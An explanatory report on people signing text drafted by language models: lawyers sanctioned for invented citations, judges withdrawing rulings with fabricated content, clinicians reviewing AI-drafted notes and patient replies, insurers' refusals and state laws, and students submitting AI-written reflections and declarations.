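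Failla entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, so it lost the case without a ruling on its arguments. Courts reserve this penalty for extreme misconduct. She found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, had repeated the misconduct despite warnings, and would probably do it again. She also let MacMull apply for his legal fees. She could forgive the letter's change of tone and its historical references, but not another false citation or Feldman's refusal to check. The penalty therefore didn't depend on his having a model write his apology, though that surely counted against him. Most of the penalty fell on his client, which, as far as the opinion shows, had no part in the misconduct.

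### A denial supported by invented cases

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* never admitted that AI wrote his explanation, but in *Ader v. Ader*, a family dispute over a guarantee for a $13 million loan, the lawyer for the son, Jason Ader, eventually conceded the main point. When the other side found invented quotations in a brief, the lawyer first said they were paraphrases that had accidentally ended up inside quotation marks (Cohen, 2025). But some of them contained bracketed changes and notes such as "citation omitted", which don't belong in a paraphrase.

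When the other side asked for sanctions, the lawyer filed a brief in which he "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI and complained that no forensic analysis proved he had. This brief contained four nonexistent citations, seven invented quotations, and three cases that did not support the points he cited them for. Under questioning at the hearing, he conceded that AI had generated false material in both briefs, and blamed staff who had said every quotation was accurate. Cohen ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay the other side's costs of dealing with the false material and referred the lawyer to disciplinary authorities.

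Cohen's finding covers the false citations and quotations. He did not decide whether a model also wrote the denial around them, although he did conclude that counsel had relied on unvetted AI to defend the use of unvetted AI. The concession makes the finding both firmer and narrower than Failla's.

Other lawyers have filed more false material after a warning, though no court found that AI wrote their explanations. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, a lawyer cited 23 nonexistent cases, more than half of them after he knew of the problem, according to the judgment as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Perhaps these lawyers could not write a brief in time without AI.

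### Two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings because lawyers had found in them the same kinds of errors that courts were punishing lawyers for making.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against CorMedix. The opinion misstated earlier cases and contained false quotations, some attributed to the defendants. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July blocking a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that were not in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who may not exist.

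In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was involved. They replied through the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, which broke his chambers' rules and the law school's. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the case file.

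Both judges said that staff had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual levels of review and the software check of its citations. Neither said whether they had read the draft before it came out under their name. Their letters are dated a day apart and share several passages almost word for word, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Presumably one person drafted both letters, or one judge borrowed from the other. Officials often coordinate their replies to Congress, so it would be unfair to make much of this, but the letters were meant to be separate accounts of what had gone wrong in each judge's chambers.

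Neals put in writing his existing spoken ban on clerks and interns using generative AI to research or draft opinions, and he strengthened the review process. The written ban alone would not have stopped the intern, who was already breaking the spoken one. Wingate's new rules address errors whatever their source. A second law clerk now independently reviews every draft, and the final version must have printed copies of all cited cases attached.

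Skipping the review can't be the whole explanation in Mississippi. Three days after the first order, Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent case. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, but Wingate's letter to the Senate does not mention it. The Fifth Circuit did mention it. On 22 October 2026, the court threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors" and what the majority saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the state can enforce the law again while the case continues, so the plaintiffs have lost their protection in the meantime.

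The appeals judges imposed no penalty on Wingate. The Ninth Circuit had told lawyers that leaving the checking to subordinates was no excuse, and Grassley argued that the same must hold for judges. He also pointed out that well-resourced parties had caught the errors in both cases. A person without a lawyer might never have noticed them.

### What courts allow judges to do

Like officials, judges are expected to give their real reasons, and courts disagree about whether AI may help them. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, is among the strictest. Under its November 2024 guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, to analyze evidence in preparation for them, or even to proofread a draft judgment.

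The US federal courts are more permissive. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes interim guidance that it sent out on 31 July 2025, after both withdrawn rulings had been issued. The guidance allows judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. It recommends that they independently verify everything a model produces and consider whether to disclose its use. They remain accountable for the result. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Much of this text is routine and contains less of the judge's own reasoning than the part of an opinion that explains who wins.

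The New York state courts' AI policy limits judges and staff to approved tools. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* quotes a senior judge's statement that AI is "not designed to replace human judgment".

Practice in American federal courts varies considerably. A survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), found that one in three permitted AI in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own rules, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

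The strict rule fits the purpose of a judgment better, but nobody outside a judge's chambers can tell whether the judge follows it. The permissive rule is more practical and relies mainly on verification as a safeguard. Verification would have caught the invented plaintiffs in Mississippi, but it does much less to prevent a judge from asking a model for an analysis, confirming that every citation is real, and signing reasoning that no person worked out.

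### The penalties of 2026

Mike Sethi and William Rounds represented a family seeking asylum in *LNU v. Blanche*. Sethi signed the briefs and Rounds argued the appeal. Law graduates without a license to practice had written the briefs, and neither lawyer normally checked the graduates' citations. The firm prohibited AI, which both lawyers gave as their reason for not suspecting its use.

Before the hearing, Rounds discovered that two of the cited cases did not exist. Sethi told the court that these were typographical errors, and that "Eduardo v. Garland" should have been *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" *Lai v. Holder*. The substitutes had different volume and page numbers and did not support the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was "possible".

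The judges inferred that both lawyers had known the typing story was false. Although the family won its appeal, the judges suspended the lawyers from practice before the court for six months. They wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted using AI at the start. Each lawyer must also pay $2,500, and for two years every lawyer at the firm must attach a sworn statement about AI use to each filing, according to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*.

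Five days later, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* because both sides had filed invented citations. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, covers both orders. The table compares them with other penalties, using figures from NYSBA and the court opinions.

| Case | Main penalty |
|---|---|
| *LeTennier*, New York | $5,000 for the false citations, and $2,500 for a frivolous appeal |
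| *Flycatcher*, New York | Client lost the case |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon | About $95,000 in the other side's fees, and a further $15,500 |
| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each and six months' suspension |
| *Withers*, Mississippi | All four lawyers removed, two of them barred from the district for two years |

Some courts are more lenient. In *McCarthy v. DEA*, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia gave a lawyer only a reprimand because it had never warned the profession about unverified AI research. One judge dissented, arguing that lawyers needed no warning.

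#### Whether penalties have slowed the flow

New cases have kept coming. By June 2026, French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,000 American cases involving invented material. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports.

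Penalties may still have an effect. If three times as many lawyers used AI and each was half as likely to file something false, the number of cases would still rise by 50%. Courts are also slow. Feldman's sanction came more than seven months after his first brief, so many rulings from autumn 2026 probably concern briefs filed before the heavier penalties of June.

In theory, small fines are a weak deterrent. Feldman's brief cited about 60 cases, and reading them at ten minutes each would take ten hours. A lawyer who expected a 1-in-50 chance of a $5,000 fine would be risking $100 on average to save those ten hours. The calculation changes considerably if the lawyer also risks suspension or losing the client's case. But it can't explain why Feldman filed another false citation when the judge was already checking his work. Nor can it explain why a young associate in another Mississippi case,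 *Billups*, who told the court she had been lazy, drafted at least ten filings with invented material even though she had taken a course on the ethics of AI.

We can't tell from these numbers how often lawyers or judges let a model do their thinking. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not systematically track AI-related sanctions, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Cases also come to light only if someone checks the citations. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not flag the two nonexistent cases, and Cohen notes in *Ader* that nobody has much reason to look up a false case cited for an uncontroversial point. A court could learn how often lawyers file invented citations by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, but it would still miss a lawyer who has a model write the whole argument and then deletes the false citations.

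## Clinicians who sign AI-written notes, messages and refusals

Clinicians have to explain their decisions in their notes as well as record them, as judges do in their opinions. American clinicians usually write notes in four parts: what the patient reports, what they found by examination and testing, an assessment explaining what is probably wrong and what else it could be, and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.

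The next clinician to treat the patient needs this reasoning to know how far to rely on the conclusion. Suppose a doctor writes that chest pain is probably muscular because pressing on the chest makes it worse. If the pain later comes on when the patient climbs stairs, a second doctor can see that the original reason doesn't explain the new symptom. The second doctor couldn't tell this from a note that said only "muscular chest pain".

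Insurers and courts read the reasoning too. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. One said that billing and legal protection depend on documenting the thought process, including the diagnoses a doctor considered and ruled out.

A clinician who signs a note confirms that they have checked it, that it describes the visit accurately, and that the judgments in it are their own. They need not have typed it, since doctors have long dictated notes or employed human scribes.

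Language models now draft notes from recorded visits and replies to patients' messages, and may also draft the reasons for approving or refusing insurance cover. With a visit note, the doctor has normally examined the patient and decided what to do before the model writes it. A doctor answering a message may see the model's advice before forming a view. An insurer's reviewer usually doesn't meet the patient, so the written reasons may be the only visible sign that anyone considered the case.

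### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician edits the draft and signs it into the patient's record. Unless the model invents something or has access to other records, the draft can contain only what somebody said aloud. If a doctor rules out a blood clot without saying so, the scribe can't record that judgment.

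*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined clinicians' edits to the assessment and plan, the part of a note that contains the reasoning, in notes from 30,000 American visits. An AI scribe made by the researchers' company, Abridge, had drafted the notes. More than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Clinicians may have added a test result the model had never received, or a judgment they had not voiced. The figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to identify and label the edits, but it suggests that many clinicians still add something of their own to the reasoning.

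Clinicians also correct how certain the draft sounds. One told Guo and colleagues that "possibly this" in conversation became a definite statement in the note. Another found that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor had said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Some of these corrections also guard against lawsuits, as when a specialist with real doubt writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out.

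*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Only 4.1% of the edits changed the level of certainty, while 40% involved tests or procedures, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. In one note, after a negative blood test, the clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug reaction. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct.

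#### How much clinicians change

Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed. They counted everyday medical terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical ones, such as "hypertension". Only four of the 207 clinicians they classified accepted their drafts essentially unchanged.

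Clinicians edited the assessment and plan differently from the history, the section that contains the patient's account of the illness.

| Average per section | History | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday terms deleted | 18.8 | 13.2 |
| Everyday terms added | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Clinical terms added | 5.0 | 9.2 |

They mostly trimmed the history, but added nearly twice as many terms to the assessment and plan. This fits Jeong and colleagues' finding that clinicians often supply missing material there. However, we can't tell from a count of terms whether clinicians added new reasoning or only changed the wording, and one of the most common substitutions was "treatment" for "therapy".

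Clinicians change many drafts very little. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. In the 960 notes with data on edits, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they signed 14.9% of these notes unchanged. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study of 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero.

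A clinician may have read a note without editing it, but some drafts do need changing. The Davis physicians rated 356 of their own drafts and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

If such errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about 0.8% of all notes (14.9% × 5.3%), or about 60 in the pilot, would have entered the record with one. The real number may be lower, because physicians are more likely to leave a good draft alone, or higher, because a physician can edit a note and still miss its worst error.

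Frequent editing doesn't guarantee better care either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed simulated patients, diagnosed them, wrote the reasons for its diagnosis, and drafted notes and patient messages for a doctor to approve. Doctors approved the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They edited the plan in 50% to 60% of cases and the assessment less often.

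Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. The drafts may have needed little improvement. But many of the edits only shortened the text, and some removed the reasons for the possible diagnoses. A hospital that measured oversight by the number of edits would have treated these edits as evidence of review.

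### Replies drafted to patients

Patients can send their doctors messages through an online portal, and more than 100 American health systems use models to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practicing primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

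- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the sick child, and only one corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

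At least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited the reply and left the error in.

Most of the doctors liked the drafts. Nineteen found them helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use, even though more than a fifth were faulty. The researchers suspect automation bias, among other causes, and suggest that a run of good drafts made the doctors less vigilant.

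The simulation was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive their replies. It also doesn't show how many of the urgent symptoms the same doctors would have missed without a draft. That comparison matters less for the misspelled drug and the outdated vaccine advice, because the drafts introduced those errors. Today's models would probably handle these four messages better, but the relevant finding here is how poorly the doctors checked the drafts.

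In practice, clinicians ignore most drafted replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that clinicians in real clinics used few drafts and almost always edited those they sent. The doctors in Biro's simulation had been told to work from the drafts, so they may have relied on them more than doctors normally do. Low use limits how many patients a bad draft can reach, but it doesn't show that clinicians check the drafts they do use any better.

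### Whether the drafts save time or improve care

Evidence is mixed on whether AI drafts save clinicians time when they reply to patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports research at New York University in which clinicians who used a draft answered about 20 seconds faster. But the system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and clinicians may have spent some of the time they saved looking through drafts they didn't need.

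Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The study compared AI-drafted replies with what doctors write, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Both findings could be right if doctors use the drafts that suit them and discard the rest.

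The case for ambient scribes is stronger. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study linking them to modest reductions in the time clinicians spend on records. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time, although clinicians are also likely to use it more if it works well for them. Clinicians in Guo and colleagues' interviews still complained about long drafts and extra copying and pasting.

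AI-drafted notes can also be better organized. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, one by the AI and one by the clinician for the same appointment. The AI's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The AI's notes scored higher for thoroughness and organization but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to show whether AI notes are generally less accurate.

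Doctors do most of their thinking about a patient before the model starts writing the visit note, so the model can save them time without reducing that thinking. But a doctor who accepts a drafted reply to a message they haven't read saves time by not thinking about the message.

### Chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Clinicians can also use a general-purpose chatbot as a scribe by pasting patient information into it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, gives its staff two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work involving patient information. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examines how clinicians use them.

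The VA could not tell the inspectors how many clinicians used the chatbots for patient care. The best evidence came from an internal app where staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes. Because staff chose to share them, the prompts show what clinicians use the chatbots for but not how often they use them.

The VA already had a separate tool, Ambient AI Scribe, that drafts notes from visits. Because the VA classified this scribe as "high-impact", it had to test the tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. It applied none of these safeguards to the chatbots, even though most clinical prompts had a similar purpose.

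VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that individual users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text, such as a note based on a transcript. One VA leader described the policy as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". In practice, this left the clinician who signed the note as the main safeguard.

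The inspectors found no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards, so the VA can't search past notes for a pattern of AI errors. They also searched the VA's patient safety reports, about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and staff might record a wrong dose without knowing or mentioning that a chatbot had written it.

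To show the potential for harm, the inspectors cited outside research that found a 1.5% hallucination rate in AI-written clinical text, with 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. They did not measure the error rate of the VA's own chatbots, so the report documents missing safeguards, not harm to patients.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They disclosed this and said they had used tested prompts, compared the output with the source material and taken full responsibility for the report. This is a reasonable model of using AI openly, though readers have to trust that the checking was done, as they do with a clinician's signature.

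The VA accepted all three of the report's recommendations, one only in principle, and set a target date of April 2027. It plans to define which clinical uses are allowed, with penalties for misuse, and to decide whether the chatbots need the same safeguards as the scribe. It is also adding AI to its safety reporting. The under secretary who signed the response has since resigned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026). Robles reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (2026) that the department is extending its ambient scribe to more clinicians.

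### Reasons for refusing insurance cover

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment that they don't consider medically necessary. In California, an insurer must explain the clinical reasons for such a refusal in writing and give the treating doctor the name of the professional responsible. This rule, which predates language models, requires both a justification and a sign-off.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count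 as AI.

Other states have since passed similar laws, with different wording.

| State law | In force since | Main rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgment |

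State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and these employers cover most Americans insured through work. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance program for older people, also require insurers to base each decision on the individual patient and have a qualified clinician review the case before they refuse care on medical grounds.

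These laws regulate who makes the decision. A California physician who reads the file, decides to refuse and then has a language model write the explanation could comply with SB 1120. A physician who approves a model's refusal without opening the file would break it. Both would produce the same kind of letter. Arizona's rule comes closest to addressing this, because it also bars the medical director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A regulator would still need evidence of how the director reached the decision.

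#### Signing in bulk

The best-known cases of insurers' doctors signing without reading involve older software. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of accepted reasons for a test or procedure. When it was not, Cigna's doctors could refuse payment in batches without opening the patients' files. They refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

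At that rate, reviewing all 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it applied to inexpensive procedures, and that reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. An automatic rule may be a sensible way to handle cheap, routine claims, but a doctor's signature on its decisions is misleading because it suggests that a doctor considered the individual case.

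UnitedHealth's nH Predict, also not a language model, used data on earlier patients to estimate how long someone would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff in this position might read every file and still have little freedom to disagree with the prediction. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that clinicians make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the coverage refusals go forward.

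There is much less public evidence that insurers' reviewers use language models to write the reasons for their decisions. Doctors have openly used chatbots to write requests for cover and appeals against refusals. This may benefit their patients, since a doctor with little time for paperwork can contest more refusals.

If insurers' reviewers also sign AI-written refusals, bulk refusals will become harder to recognize, because each letter could cite the patient's own age, diagnosis and previous treatment. ProPublica was able to expose bulk refusals by Cigna's doctors because it obtained internal records of how long they spent on them. SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect an insurer's software, but it doesn't require the insurer to record how long a reviewer had the file open or who drafted the reasons.

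## Students and trainees asked to show their own thinking

Doctors start justifying themselves in writing as students. At Imperial College London, second-year medical students write a reflection on a clinical placement and discuss it in a small group, and a facilitator signs off those who have done both. The school requires the reflection because working out what happened, and what to do differently next time, should teach the student something; no patient's treatment depends on the text. A student who has a model write it can still hand in a reflection without doing the thinking it was meant to prompt.

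Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, found that only four of 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, prohibited AI by default. Most of those that allowed AI required students to declare it, and 21 mentioned questioning students or checking how they had worked. Teachers can ask students to show their own thinking in several ways, but AI can help students fake the evidence for each of them.

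| Assignment | What the teacher hopes to see | What a model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | What the student thought and learned | A believable experience with a lesson |
| Declaration of AI use | Where the student had help | A tidy account of modest use |
| Critique of AI output | Whether the student can judge a model's work | A list of faults |
| Record of drafts | How the text developed | Earlier versions, with corrections |

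Critiques are meant to make students question what a model tells them. In *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), students received feedback on their writing from both ChatGPT and classmates, and compared the two in reflection notes. One wrote that the AI's comments were "more numerous but often remained superficial". That may well be true, but a chatbot would probably write the same thing if asked to criticize a chatbot. A student who has the model criticize its own feedback can produce a critique without questioning that feedback themselves.

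### Reflections that students may not have written

In autumn 2025, first-year students at an Estonian university took a course on digital skills and AI. After each weekly lecture they wrote a reflection of 300 to 350 words, got feedback on it from a chatbot, and added a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful. The course encouraged them to write unaided but did not ban AI. For *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), Karjus, Leoste and Õun later ran the AI detector Pangram on 2,988 of the reflections. It labeled 28% as AI-generated and another 12% as mixed. The AI-generated share rose from 8.5% in the first assignment to 40.3% in the thirteenth.

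Pangram doesn't officially support Estonian, and the researchers tested it on only 25 human texts and 25 generated ones. It got all 50 right, but a detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten could also pass a test that small. The results from the first assignment are more reassuring, because Pangram labeled only 8.5% of those reflections as AI-generated, so it can't have wrongly flagged a much larger share of the students' own texts. A constant error rate also wouldn't explain a nearly fivefold rise, although Karjus and colleagues note that students who use chatbots a lot may start to write like them.

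About 6% of the reflections went beyond describing an experience to weigh or criticize other perspectives. Pangram labeled 51% of these as AI-generated, a higher share than for shallower reflections. But the depth ratings came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which may simply tend to rate model-written prose as deep. The grading mainly rewarded completing the task, so the course's teaching assistants had little reason to check for depth or authorship, and they gave full marks to 70% of submissions.

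In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians who teach at Imperial four reflections each and asked whether a student or an AI had written each one. The clinicians got an average of 2.7 right, compared with the two expected from guessing. Depending on the topic, they recognized between 36% and 64% of the AI's reflections and between 64% and 86% of the students'. When they mistook an AI reflection for a student's, they often thought the student was excellent.

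GPT-4 wrote the AI reflections in this test, and nobody edited them. Most students would edit a model's text before submitting it, and newer models write better, so the task has probably become harder.

Other results vary widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 60 trainee teachers classified essays correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. In another, two readers of applications to a physical therapy program identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements. Some people may therefore be very good at spotting AI writing, but a university can't assume its markers are.

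Students also faked reflections before chatbots. Wraith and colleagues cite a 2011 article that coined "pre-flection" for reflections that students record before the events they are supposed to reflect on.

### Declarations that students leave blank

Declaring AI use requires much less of students than writing a reflection, since they only have to report what happened. Chahna Gonsalves studied a compulsory declaration of AI use on a coursework cover sheet at King's Business School in London. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that 74% of students did not complete the declaration. In interviews, students blamed fear of the consequences, unclear guidelines, uneven enforcement and the influence of other students. Some felt declaring AI use was like admitting to plagiarism.

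It is unclear which students the 74% covers. Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?*, an article based partly on an interview with Gonsalves, describes it as the share of students who had used AI and did not declare it, while Ansari and *Structuring Transparency* describe it as a share of all students. If it is a share of all students, some of the blank forms may have come from students who had nothing to declare. The declarations also date from around 2023, when rules on AI were new.

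The same problem affects a small survey that Ansari cites. Of 94 law students in Brazil, about 65% reported using AI, and 71% said they did not indicate when they had used it. Even if the 71% included every non-user, at least 36% of the students were using AI without saying so, which is more than half of the users.

Following up with students can get them to complete declarations of AI use, but it doesn't ensure that the declarations are true. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025) describe in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* two rounds of surveys at the London School of Economics, intended to get a declaration from everyone on two courses. Salisbury and Zaphir (2025) point out in *Four common arguments for acknowledging AI use (and why they are wrong)* that a student who writes "I did not use AI" meets the requirement even if that is false. A student who admits to generating the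 whole assignment also meets it.

Longer declarations are only slightly harder to invent. Newcastle University requires an appendix listing the tools, the reasons for using them and the prompts, and some courses at Carnegie Mellon require full prompt histories, according to Kohli. A student can still leave out a conversation. *Themes in the declared use of generative artificial intelligence* (Maguire et al., 2025) examines an assessment that allowed AI if students declared and explained their use. Many students described similar surface uses, such as proofreading. Few explained how AI had influenced their reasoning, according to *Structuring Transparency*. It may not have, but a teacher can't tell from the declaration.

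Declarations may also expose mainly the students who are honest about using AI. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 46.1% of the students surveyed supported compulsory declarations, but the paper warns that those who misuse AI may be the least willing to report it. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), based on focus groups and a survey of 1,055 British students, makes the same argument. Both arguments are based on students' incentives, since neither study could compare what students declared with what they had done.

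A blank AI declaration form is weak evidence of cheating. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities. Among those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% admitted doing so always or most of the time. Even if many of them lied, these figures suggest that far more students leave AI use undeclared than routinely defy a ban.

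### Writing histories that software can imitate

Programs such as Google Docs save earlier versions of a document, and some teachers began asking students for access to those versions. EdSurge (2024) describes this "process tracking" as an alternative to text detectors, which sometimes accuse honest students. According to an earlier guide from Times Higher Education, process tracking should work because people who write for themselves add, delete and move things around, while someone with a finished text pastes it in at once or types it straight through.

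Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes "autotypers", software that imitates a person drafting by entering a model's text into a document at human speed and adding typing errors, deletions and revisions. Companies advertise autotypers on TikTok and YouTube, often together with humanizers like the one Saha and colleagues tested. The article doesn't estimate how many students use them.

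A version history can also make an honest student look guilty. If 1,000 words appear in a document a minute before the deadline, the student may have pasted them from a chatbot or from a draft written in another program. Some honest students pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that check whether their work will set off a detector. Some companies that sell detection software to schools also make apps that help students evade it.

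### The apologies at Illinois

In autumn 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider and Karle Flanagan, discovered that students in their introductory data science course were filling in the daily attendance form without attending the lecture. They asked about 100 students for an explanation.

The students' apologies seemed heartfelt until the professors noticed that dozens of them began with "I sincerely apologize". Vigdor and Ziegler (2025), reporting for The New York Times, describe identical apologies from dozens of students, while Futurism reports nearly a hundred emails, most of them apparently written by a chatbot. In their lecture on 17 October, the professors showed the class a collage of the emails with the repeated phrase highlighted, but they did not punish anyone.

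A student columnist in The Daily Illini (2025) objected that nobody had proved the students used AI. The emails in the published picture share the one phrase but differ in their greetings and other wording. Many students on the course were also taking a required business class that taught them to write in stock professional language.

The objection is fair because dozens of emails with the same opening, though suspicious, might also come from students who copied from a friend or had all learned the same formula. The professors could have compared the emails with apologies from before ChatGPT, if they had kept any. They had much less evidence than Judge Failla did about Feldman's letter, so it was sensible not to impose penalties.

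### Language help, and who gets accused

Some students who use a model to write their sentences say the thinking is still theirs. In *Whose Voice is it Anyway?*, Maher, Byszewski and Lochnan (2026) surveyed medical students at the University of Ottawa and the doctors who coach them in reflective writing. One student thought students should supply the content but could use AI "to put it into words". One coach called reading AI-generated reflections "a waste of my time". These two might not disagree, because the student meant the wording and the coach meant whole reflections generated by AI. Other coaches were uneasy about even limited use. Only 46 of the 479 students replied, possibly because the faculty assesses their reflections and they were afraid to admit using AI.

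Help with wording matters most to people who find writing difficult for reasons unrelated to the subject. In the survey of more than 6,000 students, 32% of non-native English speakers used AI daily and another 34% weekly. Students with dyslexia or ADHD told Wonkhe that AI was often more useful than their universities' formal support.

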